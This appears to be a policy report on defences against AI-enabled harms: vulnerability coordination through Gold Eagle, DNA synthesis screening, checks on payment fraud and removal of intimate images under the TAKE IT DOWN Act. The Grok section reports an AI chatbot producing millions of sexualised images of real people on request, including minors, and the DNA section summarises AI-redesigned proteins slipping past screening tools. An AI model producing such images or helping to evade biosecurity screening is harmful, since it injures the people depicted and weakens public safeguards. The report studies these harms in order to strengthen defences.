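If several AI companies scan the same program, its maintainer may receive several reports of the same flaw. A clearinghouse can remove the duplicates, check the remaining reports and tell users which patches matter most. The White House (2026) launched one called Gold Eagle in July, under an executive order from June 2. The Treasury, CISA and the Department of War run it with industry partners. Reports arrive through an existing system at Carnegie Mellon University, where software and then human analysts sort them.

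Companies take part in Gold Eagle voluntarily, and it coordinates repairs but does not order anyone to make them, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). The launch announcement said the clearinghouse had started receiving reports of flaws but gave no figures.

A month later, specialists interviewed by Cybersecurity Dive doubted that it would help much with finding or confirming flaws. Dan Lorenc, who runs the software security firm Chainguard, thought companies had already become much better at telling real flaws from AI-generated nonsense. He saw more value in government telling people about a flaw and what to do about it. Katie Moussouris, an expert on vulnerability disclosure, warned that the Carnegie Mellon team had too few analysts and that a central store of unpatched flaws would be a tempting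 target for hackers. Alex Stamos of the security firm Corridor argued for restoring CISA's staff and partnerships instead.

Glasswing's results support Lorenc's view. Another channel for reports will do little for maintainers who already have thousands waiting, but help with writing patches and getting them installed would address the slowest steps. Moussouris urged the government to record a baseline immediately so that it could later tell whether Gold Eagle had worked. A good baseline would be the median times from report to patch and from patch to installation by power companies, hospitals and banks.

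### Whether a head start lasts

Some programmes give defenders strong models early so that they can repair their systems before attackers have similar tools. One month into Anthropic's programme, Glasswing, its partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in their software. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Anthropic also lets verified security professionals use its public models with some of the usual filters removed, and OpenAI runs a similar programme.

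Anthropic expects defenders to eventually gain a lasting advantage, because developers will be able to catch flaws before they release their code. It is less confident about the period before then, when AI finds flaws quickly and people patch them slowly. Aspen Digital lists other advantages defenders have, including legitimate access to their own systems, more computing power and far more people than attackers. But it argues that restricting models wastes these advantages, and it wants the government to provide tools and training to many more defenders.

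The advantage defenders get from early access may be short, because open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only months. A better harness, the software that gives a model its tools and memory, can narrow the gap further. Aspen Digital cites Niels Provos, a security researcher who built one and reproduced some of Mythos Preview's findings with older Claude models. Schneier goes further and denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. If he is right, early access gives defenders less of a lead than Anthropic suggests.

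In Garrity's data, attackers had so far used 14 of the 1,061 flaws that people had found with AI's help, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for all flaws. Garrity concludes that giving defenders better models is more likely to help them than to help attackers, and that the danger has been overhyped. But many of these flaws are new, and attackers may use them later. The comparison also leaves out any flaws that attackers have found with AI and kept secret.

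How long the advantage lasts probably depends on who has to fix the flaws. A browser company can fix its own code and send users the update automatically, which closes those flaws permanently. Almost seven months after Glasswing began, volunteers had patched only about one in eight of the open-source flaws Anthropic had reported. That delay is as long as the upper estimate of the preparation time, the period before open-weight models match a capability of restricted ones. For volunteer-run projects, extra maintainers would improve safety more than a better tool for finding flaws. Anthropic has started to support Alpha-Omega, an Open Source Security Foundation project that helps maintainers process bug reports.

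### Small organisations and old equipment

Many organisations will get no benefit from early access because they have nobody to use it. SANS describes businesses, many without a security team, that rely on SonicWall devices to let staff connect remotely. Two ransomware groups, Akira and Fog, were exploiting a flaw in these devices by September 2024. That December, at least 48,933 devices were still unpatched and exposed to the internet, and another wave of attacks followed in the summer of 2025. The attackers did this without Mythos-class models, so cheaper attack tools would make an existing problem worse.

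A small organisation should turn on automatic updates, require a second login step for remote access and pay a provider to run any systems it can't look after itself. It should pay particular attention to its website, because programs for managing websites, especially add-ons for WordPress, accounted for a third of the exploited flaws that VulnCheck listed in the first half of 2026. Aspen Digital suggests building on existing local help, such as university cybersecurity clinics and volunteer groups. It warns that handing out AI tools without people who can check the results would only produce more noise.

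Some equipment can't be patched. The manufacturer may have stopped supporting it, or a factory may be unable to change a custom-built control system without halting production. Owners should first replace unsupported devices that face the internet, since attackers can reach them directly and they will get no more fixes. CISA has issued a separate order, BOD 26-02, that covers these devices at federal agencies.

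If a hospital can't afford to replace an old scanner, it can put the scanner on its own part of the network, allow connections only from the one computer that needs its images, and block the scanner from the internet. The scanner's security flaws remain, but an attacker has to break into that computer first. The hospital should test this by trying to reach the scanner from other machines, and repeat the test whenever the network changes.

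## Screening DNA orders and payments

Companies whose services attackers need can protect many people at once. Someone who wants to build a virus from its published genetic sequence will almost always need synthetic DNA, and a fraudster who has deceived an accountant needs a bank to move the money. The DNA supplier and the bank can each check the request before fulfilling it, whichever AI model the attacker used.

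### How a manufacturer checks an order

Biologists write DNA, a chain of chemical units called nucleotides, as a string of letters. A synthesis company receives such a string from a customer, makes the matching DNA and ships it. Nearly all customers want the DNA for legitimate work, such as developing vaccines or gene therapies.

Screening an order usually takes four steps.

1. The company checks the customer. Staff confirm who is ordering, look for a link to a real institution, and search sanctions lists and past publications.
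2. Software compares the order with a database of sequences of concern, which come from dangerous pathogens and toxins. As *Beyond sequence similarity* explains, the software normally flags an order if its closest match is one of these.
3. A specialist reviews the match. It may be a harmless gene from a regulated organism, or the customer may have a good reason to study a dangerous one.
4. The company ships the order, asks for more information, or refuses it and tells the authorities. It keeps a record in every case.

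The second step is cheap, and free software exists for it. The first costs more because people do most of it by hand. IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), written by staff at Sentinel Bio, which funds screening projects, cites a study that put the cost at $14.04 per customer with a human reviewer and $1.18 with AI assistance, which was at least as accurate. A typical gene-length order costs $70 to $210, so the manual check is a noticeable expense for a company whose competitors skip it.

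Companies also lack an agreed list of which DNA sequences to flag. Governments have not specified one in enough detail, so companies use different databases. An industry group, the Sequence Biosecurity Risk Consortium, has sorted more than 1.1 million sequences by risk and hopes regulators will adopt its classification.

### Proteins redesigned by AI

Comparing sequences works well for detecting known threats and their close relatives. But AI design tools can propose a protein whose predicted structure is similar to that of a known threat and whose sequence is quite different, and screening software may miss it.

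Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, measured how serious this weakness was. They used open-source AI to create more than 75,000 variants of known dangerous proteins and ran them through four commercial screening systems, according to heise online's *Study*. Thousands of the variants went undetected, though all of them existed only as computer predictions.

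The researchers then helped the software's makers update it. GlobalSpec reported that in a second trial, the updated tools caught 97% of the sequences judged most dangerous. A follow-up study, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, found that two of four updated tools reliably recognised even short pieces of redesigned sequences, and that further upgrades improved the other two.

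The 3% is hard to interpret because nobody knows how many of the missed proteins would work. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) studied this with Microsoft and the DNA manufacturer Twist, using harmless proteins as stand-ins. NIST's *Biosecurity for Synthetic Nucleic Acid Sequences* reports that the redesigned proteins had the right predicted structure but did not necessarily keep their function. That is reassuring about the design tools NIST tested, though later tools may be better at preserving function.

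The update still relies on comparing sequences with a database, so a dangerous sequence that resembles nothing in it would pass. To catch such sequences, some developers are building software that predicts what a sequence does. IFP considers this necessary in the long run but less urgent than getting more companies to screen at all.

### How many companies screen in practice

Since August 2025, NIST has offered DNA manufacturers a monthly screening test. It contains 200 sequences they should flag, 200 they should clear and 600 that NIST does not grade. By July 2026, the median company detected 96.75% of the dangerous sequences. Median accuracy across all 400 graded sequences was 97.88%.

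These are good scores, but they come from companies that chose to take part and knew they were being tested. The pass mark also allows many false alarms. A company needs more than 95% detection but only 75% accuracy, so one that caught every dangerous sequence could pass while wrongly flagging almost half the harmless ones.

Unannounced orders give a better idea of how companies normally handle requests. NIST needed DNA containing fragments of viral genomes for its own work on diagnostic tests, and placed twelve such orders with several companies. The companies asked questions about nine of the orders before the DNA arrived. The other three may not all be failures, because a company could reasonably have recognised NIST as a legitimate customer.

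A test with a less trustworthy buyer had a much worse result. Esvelt (2024), a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told the US Senate that his team, with the FBI's approval, had ordered fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 companies, and 36 of them shipped the fragments.

The difference between the two results doesn't measure progress, because the buyers, orders and companies all differed. IFP describes the methods of a 2025 study with similar findings as "hotly debated", but adds that several unpublished tests support the general conclusion that current screening would not stop a determined buyer. The EBRC's *End-to-End Stress Testing (E2EST) of DNA Synthesis Screening* describes the plan for such tests, which vary both the customer and the sequence. The testers kept the results private to avoid exposing particular weaknesses, which is sensible, but outsiders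 have to take the conclusion largely on trust.

### American, European and British rules

Screening was voluntary at first. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* traces it to episodes such as the 2006 purchase of a smallpox DNA fragment from a supplier that had not properly vetted the buyer. Leading manufacturers then formed a consortium and agreed to screen.

The United States moved towards compulsion on November 5, 2026. Under a new White House policy, anyone who receives federal money for life-science research must buy synthetic DNA and RNA from approved suppliers. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit security group, sets out what a supplier must do to qualify:

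- send every order of 50 or more nucleotides through a screening service that NIST has verified,
- check its customers,
- report flagged orders, and
- keep records for at least eight years.

The 2024 framework that this policy replaces relied mainly on suppliers' own statements that they screened orders, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. Under the new policy, NIST will test their screening. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution. The requirements take effect in stages, ending in October 2027.

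NIST has a lot to do by then, and its duties under the policy depend on available funding. Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, welcomed the move from voluntary to verified screening but doubted that the money would arrive (王, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*).

The policy does not bind privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. Two bills in Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, could extend screening beyond federally funded buyers. Support for a general law is unusually broad. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) presents an open letter whose signatories include the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, and leaders of American companies that make synthetic DNA. The manufacturers have a commercial reason to sign, since a law would impose the same screening costs on competitors that don't screen.

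The European Commission proposed compulsory screening of DNA orders in December 2025 as part of a Biotech Act. In the proposal, published by the Council of the EU, the Commission objects that national rules on screening differ or do not exist. EU health ministers first debated the proposed regulation in June 2026, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts position on European biotech directive*, so it was still early in the legislative process.

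Britain has official *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers*, but no screening law. In August 2026 ministers were considering one, and one option was to amend existing legislation, according to The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026).

IFP cites an estimate that compulsory screening in Britain would return £3.50 for every £1 spent. Most of that return comes from preventing pandemics, so the estimate depends on the assumed likelihood of an engineered pandemic. That assumption can't be checked against past cases, because nobody is known to have built a biological weapon from synthetic DNA.

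### Companies outside the rules

About 200 companies worldwide make gene-length DNA. A third of them are in China, a quarter in the United States and 11% in the EU, so laws in those three places would cover about 70%. A single company that doesn't screen makes the others' screening pointless only if buyers can identify that company and face no risk in trying the others.

Suppose a malicious buyer picks companies at random. Where a company screens, it catches 90% of dangerous orders, and half of those catches lead to a police investigation that ends the plot. Otherwise the buyer tries again. If *p* is the chance that one order gets through, the chance that the buyer eventually succeeds is:

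*p* / (*p* + 0.5 × (1 − *p*))

| Share of companies that screen | Chance that one order gets through | Chance of eventual success |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 91% | 95% |
| 20% | 82% | 90% |
| 50% | 55% | 71% |
| 80% | 28% | 44% |
| 100% | 10% | 18% |

Doubling screening coverage from 10% to 20% barely helps, but each later increase helps more. In IFP's more detailed model, the benefit also rises quickly once more than 50–60% of companies screen. IFP proposes a target of 80% by 2030. Reporting matters as much as refusal, because if caught orders in the example never led to an investigation, the buyer could keep trying until one got through, even if every company screened.

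The example leaves out people who never try because they expect to be caught. IFP considers this deterrent very important, so it opposes publishing a list of companies that screen, which would also reveal which ones don't. The new American policy requires such a list, since researchers need to know where they may buy. A law covering every supplier would remove most of the conflict, at least within one country.

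American funding rules can influence companies abroad. IFP spoke to a German manufacturer that adopted a better screening tool because its customers wanted to remain eligible for American grants. A company that sells only to private buyers has no such incentive.

### Machines that make DNA in the laboratory

A benchtop synthesiser prints DNA in the customer's own laboratory, so no supplier sees the order. The manufacturer can check who buys the machine, but that check can't show what the buyer will make with it three years later.

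The 2024 American framework covered sales of DNA synthesis machines. The 2026 policy goes further and requires new machines to refuse any job that a verified screening service has not authorised. It allows limited offline use under conditions that NIST must approve. The requirement doesn't cover machines already in laboratories. 王 reports that Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University regards those machines as a continuing risk because the policy only encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy-backs.

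IFP thinks the number of machines in use is still small, and that building controls into new machines is far easier than adding them to thousands of old ones. In June 2026, it knew of nobody working full-time on the problem.

Gronvall also points out that some ways of modifying a pathogen don't start with synthetic DNA. Collections of live pathogens therefore need their own controls. DNA screening makes one important route harder, but whether it does so well enough to justify releasing models with strong biological capabilities is a separate question.

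### Checking a payment

In impersonation fraud, the victim makes the payment willingly because the fraudster poses as a boss, a supplier or a relative. AI can now imitate that person's voice or face. In early 2024, Hong Kong police described a video call between an employee of the engineering firm Arup and deepfakes of the chief financial officer and other colleagues. The employee sent about HK$200 million (US$25 million) in 15 transfers and discovered the fraud only after contacting head office.

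Four checks can stop such a payment, and none of them requires anyone to recognise a deepfake.

In a callback check, the employee ends the call and rings the person on a number the company already had, because the fraudster will answer any number given in the suspicious message. This is probably the best check for a small firm, as it takes a few minutes and works even against a perfect imitation.

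In a name check, the payer's bank asks the recipient's bank whether the account belongs to the named person or company before any money is sent. Large British banks began doing this in 2020, and banks in the euro area have had to offer it since October 2025. The check catches a fraudster who claims that a regular supplier has changed its account, but it doesn't help if the victim has been given the account holder's real name and a plausible story about who that is.

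A bank can delay a payment that is unusual for the customer, such as a first payment of £80,000 to a new account. Since October 2024, British banks have been able to hold suspicious payments for up to 72 hours longer than before. The delay helps only if someone uses it to make enquiries, ideally by talking to the customer away from the fraudster.

Companies can require a second employee to authorise large payments. The second employee should check the invoice and make a separate call. Suppose the first employee falls for 10% of fraudulent requests and the second for 20%. If their mistakes are independent, 2% of fraudulent requests get through. If the second employee relies on the first one's account of the video call, the figure is closer to 10%.

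### What payment fraud costs

In 2024, the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received about 21,000 complaints of business email compromise, with losses of about $2.8 billion. Criminals who commit this fraud typically impersonate an executive or supplier, or take over a real email account. The industry body UK Finance counted about £451 million in losses that year from all frauds in which victims sent the money themselves, including fake online sales and romance scams.

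Both figures leave out victims who told nobody, and neither separates frauds that used AI from those that didn't. A count of AI-related complaints would be only a rough guide, because many victims can't tell whether a voice was cloned. Investigated cases such as Arup's are firmer evidence and show what is possible, but they don't show how often it happens.

The larger fraud figures are forecasts. Deloitte, a consultancy that advises banks, projected that generative AI could help push American fraud losses from $12.3 billion in 2023 to $40 billion by 2027. That projection covers all the fraud that AI might enable under certain assumptions about growth, so it isn't a sound basis for estimating what a callback rule would save a company.

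Evidence of what the checks prevent is even weaker. The losses UK Finance recorded rose from about £421 million in 2020 to £583 million in 2021, just after the large banks introduced name matching. Losses might have risen further without it, and criminals may have switched to frauds it can't catch, so the rise doesn't show that name matching failed. A bank could learn more by introducing a check for randomly chosen groups of customers at different times and comparing their confirmed losses. Counting cancelled payments is easier but overstates the benefit, because some customers cancel legitimate payments out of annoyance.

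### Coverage, false alarms and missed cases

| | DNA orders | Payments |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | About 200 makers of gene-length DNA, many under no duty to screen; older benchtop machines fall outside the new US rules | Thousands of banks, nearly all licensed; weaker across borders and for cryptocurrency |
| False alarms | Few enough for specialists to review | Many, with customers waiting |
| A missed case | Nobody can recall a virus that has spread | A bank can sometimes freeze or recover the money |

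If a DNA company receives 100,000 orders and wrongly flags 1% of them, it has 1,000 to review. A manual customer check costs $14.04, so the reviews cost about 14 cents per order, averaged over all orders. Suppose a bank handles a million payments a day, 100 of them fraudulent. A filter that catches 80% of the frauds and wrongly stops 0.5% of honest payments produces 80 correct alerts and about 5,000 false ones. Staff can't investigate all of these thoroughly, so the bank has to reserve long delays for the largest or strangest payments and use a quick warning for the rest.

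A missed case can also do more harm in DNA screening than in payment screening. A bank can accept some misses because it may be able to stop the money at the next account, and some victims are entitled to reimbursement. A DNA company should hold a doubtful order even if the customer is probably honest, because delaying an experiment by a week does little harm compared with a pandemic.

### What makes a checkpoint strong

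Screening is easier to enforce when few companies control the service. A regulator can inspect 200 manufacturers, but it would struggle to supervise every shop that sells laboratory glassware. There are far more banks, but licensing partly makes up for this because a bank that ignores the rules can lose the right to operate.

The attacker must also have no easy substitute for what is being screened. IFP and its research partners compared synthetic DNA with more than 200 other possible points of intervention, from pipettes to safety cabinets, and found none as promising. For example, restricting the broth laboratories use to grow bacteria would achieve little because hobbyists make their own from food supplements. A payment check is weaker in this respect if the fraudster can persuade the victim to pay with gift cards or cryptocurrency instead.

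A request can be screened on its own only if it contains enough information to tell whether it is risky. A DNA order shows what the customer wants to make, but a bank transfer to a fraudster can look exactly like one to a builder. Payment checks therefore depend heavily on outside information, such as a phone call or the name on the account.

Finally, reviewers need time to check a request before the harm becomes hard to reverse. A DNA company can investigate before it ships an order. An instant payment arrives in seconds, so the bank has to hold it to allow time for review. Benchtop synthesisers could create a similar problem for DNA, with thousands of machines in place of 200 companies and little time for a person to check a job before it starts. Controls built into each machine would then have to do most of the screening, and it is cheapest for governments to require them while few machines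 are in use.

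## Getting intimate images removed

A person whose intimate picture is online without their consent usually finds out after others have seen it, and then has to get it taken down site by site. American law now covers both real photographs, such as those leaked by a former partner, and fakes made with AI.

### A request from start to finish

Suppose a woman in Ohio learns that an anonymous account has posted a realistic fake nude of her on a large forum. Under the US *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), she can require the forum to remove it. This part of the Act took effect on May 19, 2026, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces it. Her request might go as follows.

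1. She saves the address of the post, the name of the account and a screenshot. If the picture showed someone under 18, she should save only the address and name, because keeping a copy could be a crime.
2. She finds the forum's removal form. The forum must offer a way to make requests and explain it in plain language. In its guidance for businesses, the FTC suggests letting people report directly from the picture, and reminds platforms that the Act also protects people who have no account.
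3. She sends a written request. It must contain her signature (an electronic one will do), enough information to find the picture, her contact details, and a short statement that she believes in good faith that she did not consent to its publication. Someone she authorises, such as a lawyer, can send it for her.
4. The forum gives her a tracking number. The Act doesn't mention one, but the FTC wants platforms to issue them so that the victim, the company and the police know they are discussing the same picture.
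5. If the forum receives a valid request at 10 a.m. on Monday, it must remove the picture as soon as possible, and by 10 a.m. on Wednesday at the latest. By then it must also have made reasonable efforts to find and remove any "known identical copies". She doesn't have to report each copy.
6. The forum tells her that it has removed the picture, or why it hasn't.
7. If the picture is still up after 48 hours, she can complain at TakeItDown.ftc.gov, as FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) explains.

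The FTC can seek a civil penalty of up to $53,088 per violation. That money would not go to her, and the Act gives her no right to sue the forum herself. Whoever posted the picture may have committed a crime, punishable by up to two years in prison, or three if the victim is a minor.

### What the Act leaves out

The Act covers pictures that show bare private parts or sexual acts, and a fake counts only if a reasonable person could not tell it from a real photograph. Techdirt's *Hey Platforms* points out that a fake picture of the woman in a bikini would not qualify. People will probably use the form for such pictures anyway.

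The duty to search for copies covers only identical ones. The person depicted may have to send a new request if someone crops the picture, adds a caption or spends a few seconds generating another fake of them.

The Act also covers private messages, because its definition of a platform includes services for sharing messages and excludes email but not messaging apps. In practice, a victim can't report images that she has no way to see, and Indicator's *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes* notes that many of these images circulate in private groups as disappearing messages.

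The Act also applies to websites that make a business of publishing such pictures, but an anonymous operator abroad can ignore it. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) examined three forums that host sexual deepfakes, from November 2024 to September 2025. Midway through that period, the House of Representatives passed the Act, and within a week MrDeepfakes, one of the best-known deepfake sites, closed because a supplier had withdrawn. The researchers used activity in the forums' other pornographic sections to estimate how much deepfake activity there would have been without these two events. Actual activity stayed at or above the estimate on all three forums.

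The study's data end eight months before platforms had to accept removal requests, so it shows only that the prospect of the law did not deter these users. On one forum, activity had begun rising before the vote, so the closure of MrDeepfakes can't explain all the increase. *It Takes a Forum* (2026), another study of such communities, concludes that no single measure is likely to be enough. It recommends stricter rules for the payment processors, file-sharing services and model repositories that these communities depend on.

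### Finding copies with hashes

A platform can find copies of a reported picture by hash matching, and a victim can use the same method before anyone has posted the picture. If a man threatens to publish intimate photos of his former girlfriend, she can select the photos on her phone using StopNCII, a free service for adults. The service computes a hash of each photo on her phone, so the photos never leave it. StopNCII then shares the hashes with participating companies, which compare them with the pictures their users upload. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children runs a similar service, Take It Down, for pictures of people under 18.

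A victim needs a copy of the picture to submit its hash to StopNCII, and the service has no effect on sites that don't take part. Because StopNCII never receives the picture, somebody could submit the hash of a lawful one, so a company should look at a matching picture before removing it.

As with model files, exact matching fails if even a tiny part of a picture changes, and many platforms compress pictures on upload.

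Perceptual hashing tolerates small changes to a picture. A simple version shrinks the picture to a grid of 64 grey squares and records a 1 for each square brighter than average and a 0 for each darker one. Compression changes few of these bits, so the software can treat two pictures as a match if, say, no more than six bits differ. Cropping or mirroring the picture moves its contents to different squares and may still prevent a match.

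Allowing more bits to differ between two hashes catches more edited copies but also produces more false matches. Suppose a platform compares 100 million uploaded pictures a day with a list of a million 64-bit hashes, and that the hashes of unrelated pictures agree only by chance. If the software allows six bits to differ, it will produce about 450 false matches a day. If it allows 12, about one upload in five will match something on the list by accident.

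With a longer hash of 256 bits, matches between unrelated pictures are extremely rare, even if the software allows about 30 bits to differ. The remaining false matches mostly involve pictures that look alike, such as two shots from the same session when the person agreed to publish only one.

It isn't clear how much of this the Act requires. Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), a law firm's summary, says the meaning of "reasonable efforts" is uncertain and advises platforms to consider perceptual hashing. Exact matching may satisfy the Act's wording, which refers only to identical copies, but it would miss many copies that look the same to a viewer.

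### Grok and the limits of removal

Removal requests and hashes can't keep up when a popular service produces new pictures faster than victims can report them. This happened in the winter of 2025–26 with Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, which also owns the social network X. Grok is a hosted model. Users could reply to a photo on X and ask Grok to alter it, and Grok would post the result publicly in the same conversation. They no longer needed a special app to make a sexual fake of a stranger, or a separate place to publish it.

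Use of the feature rose sharply after Musk posted a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini on December 31. Over the next nine days, Grok posted more than 4.4 million images, about 14 times as many as in the nine days before. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), a New York Times investigation, reported two estimates of how many of these images were sexual.

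| | The New York Times | Center for Countering Digital Hate |
|---|---|---|
| Images examined | 525,000 from January 1–7 | A random 20,000 from December 29 to January 8 |
| Method | Two AI models, with manual checks of some results | AI-assisted analysis |
| What it counted | Sexualised images of women | Sexualised images of anyone, including people in swimwear |
| Share found | At least 41% | 65% |
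| Estimated total | 1.8 million in nine days | 3 million in 11 days, including about 23,000 of children |

The 1.8 million is the safer figure to quote as a minimum. With a sample of 20,000, the sampling error on the 65% is only about one percentage point, so the estimates differ mainly because the groups counted different things over different days. The figure for children is less precise because it rests on 101 images. Sampling error alone means the true number could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000. The Center also did not examine the original photos or the users' requests, or determine whether anyone had consented, according to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*. Some of the images may therefore show people who wanted them made.

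Three million images in 11 days is about 190 a minute. If each had led to a removal request that took a moderator two minutes to check, X would have needed about 380 moderators on duty at all times. Many victims would never have known there was an image to report.

X was slow to remove even the sexualised images of children. On January 15, 29 of the 101 were still publicly visible in posts, according to Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month according to research*. Even after X removed a post, the image could still be opened through its direct address, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. Platforms should check that they have deleted the file as well as the post.

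On January 8, X began allowing only paying users to generate images through Grok's account, and the number of images fell sharply. On January 14, X said the account would no longer put real people in revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then mostly ignored requests to put people in bikinis but still put them in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The restrictions did not cover Grok's own app and website.

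Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, measured how often Grok still made sexualised images of real people on request. They collected about two million public conversations with Grok between February 19 and March 27, and analysed 50,041 in which it had made an image. An AI model flagged 2,643 of these, and a person confirmed that in 1,526 (3.05% of the 50,041) a user had asked for a sexualised picture of a real person and Grok had complied. The share is 2.94% without the 57 requests from users who said the picture was of themselves.

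The 65% and 3% figures are not comparable, so they do not establish that the rate fell. The January estimate counted every sexualised image, while Fontana and colleagues counted only confirmed requests about real people and had no comparable data from before the restrictions.

Their results suggest that X could have prevented many of the confirmed cases by suspending a small number of accounts, since nine users accounted for a fifth of the cases and 170 repeat users for more than half. X could also have blocked the requests before Grok posted anything. The developer of an open-weight image model could have done neither. Hosting gave X and xAI the means to prevent the harm, but they released the feature without adequate filters and tightened them only after a global outcry.

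### Enforcement since May 2026

In the week before the removal rules took effect, the FTC's chairman wrote to 15 large companies, including Apple, Meta, TikTok and X, to remind them of their duties (FTC, 2026). Indicator checked the reporting forms of 16 platforms and found some way to report sexual deepfakes on all but Apple's App Store. It could find no form that worked without an account on five of the 16, though two of those five promised one by the deadline.

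On May 20, the FTC sent warning letters to 12 "nudify" services, which turn photos of clothed people into fake nudes. It told each service that it seemed to lack a process for removal requests, and asked for a plan to comply within 48 hours (FTC, 2026). The letters were not formal findings that anyone had broken the law. It is easy to prove that a service has no removal process, but adding one would do little for a victim whose picture a customer has already downloaded and posted elsewhere.

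As of early December, there were no publicly known FTC lawsuits or penalties under the removal rules. No figures were publicly available on how many requests platforms receive or how many they meet on time, and the Act doesn't require platforms to publish them.

Criminal enforcement has moved faster. Prosecutors had won one conviction and announced two arrests by the time the removal rules began, according to Inside Privacy (2026). Raw Story's *Red flags fly over Melania's 'signature tool' for Trump DOJ* (2026) described a burst of further cases in July and said some of them raised serious questions.

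Some evidence suggests that legal pressure works. Techopedia's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act Gives Platforms 48 Hours to Remove Deepfakes* (2026) describes a test from before the Act in which researchers posted 50 AI-generated nudes on X. They reported 25 as copyright violations and 25 under X's own rule against non-consensual nudity. X removed all the images reported for copyright and, in three weeks, none of the others. Copyright law exposes a platform to damages if it ignores a valid notice, while at that time X risked little by ignoring its own rule. Repeating the test now would help show whether the Act has changed anything.

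### British and EU rules

| | US Take It Down Act | UK Online Safety Act, as passed in 2023 | EU Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 48 hours after a valid request | "Swiftly", once the platform knows of illegal content | No fixed number of hours; the platform must act in a timely way |
| Can the uploader object? | The Act gives no right to appeal | Yes, through the platform's complaints process | Yes; most platforms must give reasons and offer an appeal |
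| Maximum fine | $53,088 per violation | £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher | 6% of worldwide annual turnover |

The British Act is broader than the American one because it requires platforms to assess and reduce the risk that users will encounter illegal content, as well as respond to reports. Ofcom, the regulator, began enforcing these duties in March 2025 and has sent formal demands for information to two of the three forums that Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro studied. Ministers have since moved to tighten the rules on intimate images, so a platform should check whether a fixed deadline now applies.

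EU law similarly requires the largest platforms to assess the risks their services create, and in early 2026 the European Commission opened an investigation into X over Grok on this basis. The Commission doesn't have to show that X mishandled any particular request, so this approach suits a case like Grok much better than the American one. The EU's ban on nudifier systems goes further and applies to the tools themselves.

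Minnesota has tried something similar with a law against nudification technology. In July 2026, xAI sued to block it. Masnick (2026), in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, condemns these tools but considers the law far too broad and clearly unconstitutional.

### False requests, over-removal and encryption

Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford University, writing in Techdirt, thinks the American law will lead platforms to remove lawful pictures. The deadline is short, there is no penalty for a false request, and platforms are immune from claims over lawful pictures they remove in good faith. Suppose a moderator thinks a request is 95% likely to be false, and that the FTC would penalise one wrongful refusal in a hundred. The expected penalty for refusing is still about $27, compared with nothing for removing the picture.

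Pfefferkorn is especially worried that opponents of sex workers and transgender people could file false requests to remove pictures those people chose to publish. She also fears political misuse, since President Trump told Congress that he would use the law himself.

Under the Act, a request must be signed and give a reason. The Act covers only intimate images, and the FTC can penalise only a failure to comply "reasonably". These limits protect an uploader only if the platform takes the time to check. American copyright law lets uploaders contest a removal and makes people who knowingly send false notices liable for damages. Congress could have copied both rules. EU law offers some similar protection by requiring platforms to temporarily stop processing reports from people who often submit plainly unfounded ones.

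A platform can fix much of this itself by telling uploaders why it removed a picture, offering a quick appeal and restoring pictures it removed by mistake. It should also publish how many requests it received and rejected, how long removals took and how many it reversed. Tech Policy Press' *The TAKE IT DOWN Act Is US Law* argues that abusive requests also hurt victims by undermining trust in the whole system.

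On a messaging service with end-to-end encryption, only the sender and recipients can read a message, so the company can't search for copies of a picture. Critics fear that the Act will push companies to scan pictures on users' phones or give up encryption. Companies have a decent defence, because the Act requires only reasonable efforts to remove *known* copies, and a company doesn't know about pictures it can't see. A recipient can still report a picture by forwarding it to the company. But Congress exempted email and not encrypted messaging, and until a court or the FTC settles the question, a cautious company may decide that encryption is a legal risk.

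### What victims experience

Many victims never report the abuse. *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* (2025), a survey in several countries, found that embarrassment and helplessness kept people from telling anyone, and that few used the existing tools or found them helpful. Other research that Fontana and colleagues cite found that victims often find platforms' reporting processes opaque and hostile. Counts of removal requests, like those in incident databases, are therefore a poor guide to how much harm occurs.

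Removal can help even if it is incomplete. Pfefferkorn has found that victims fear that an employer or a new partner who looks them up will find the pictures. Taking a picture off the major platforms and out of search results reduces that risk, even if a copy remains on an obscure forum.

Victims also have to find the free forms, and Indicator reports that advertisements for paid services can push the forms down the search results. Some paid services may make things worse. In October 2026, a court temporarily halted the activities of Digital Forensics at the request of the FTC (2026), which alleges that the company misled people being blackmailed with intimate images into believing it would identify the blackmailers and end the attacks.

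## Obtaining correction and compensation

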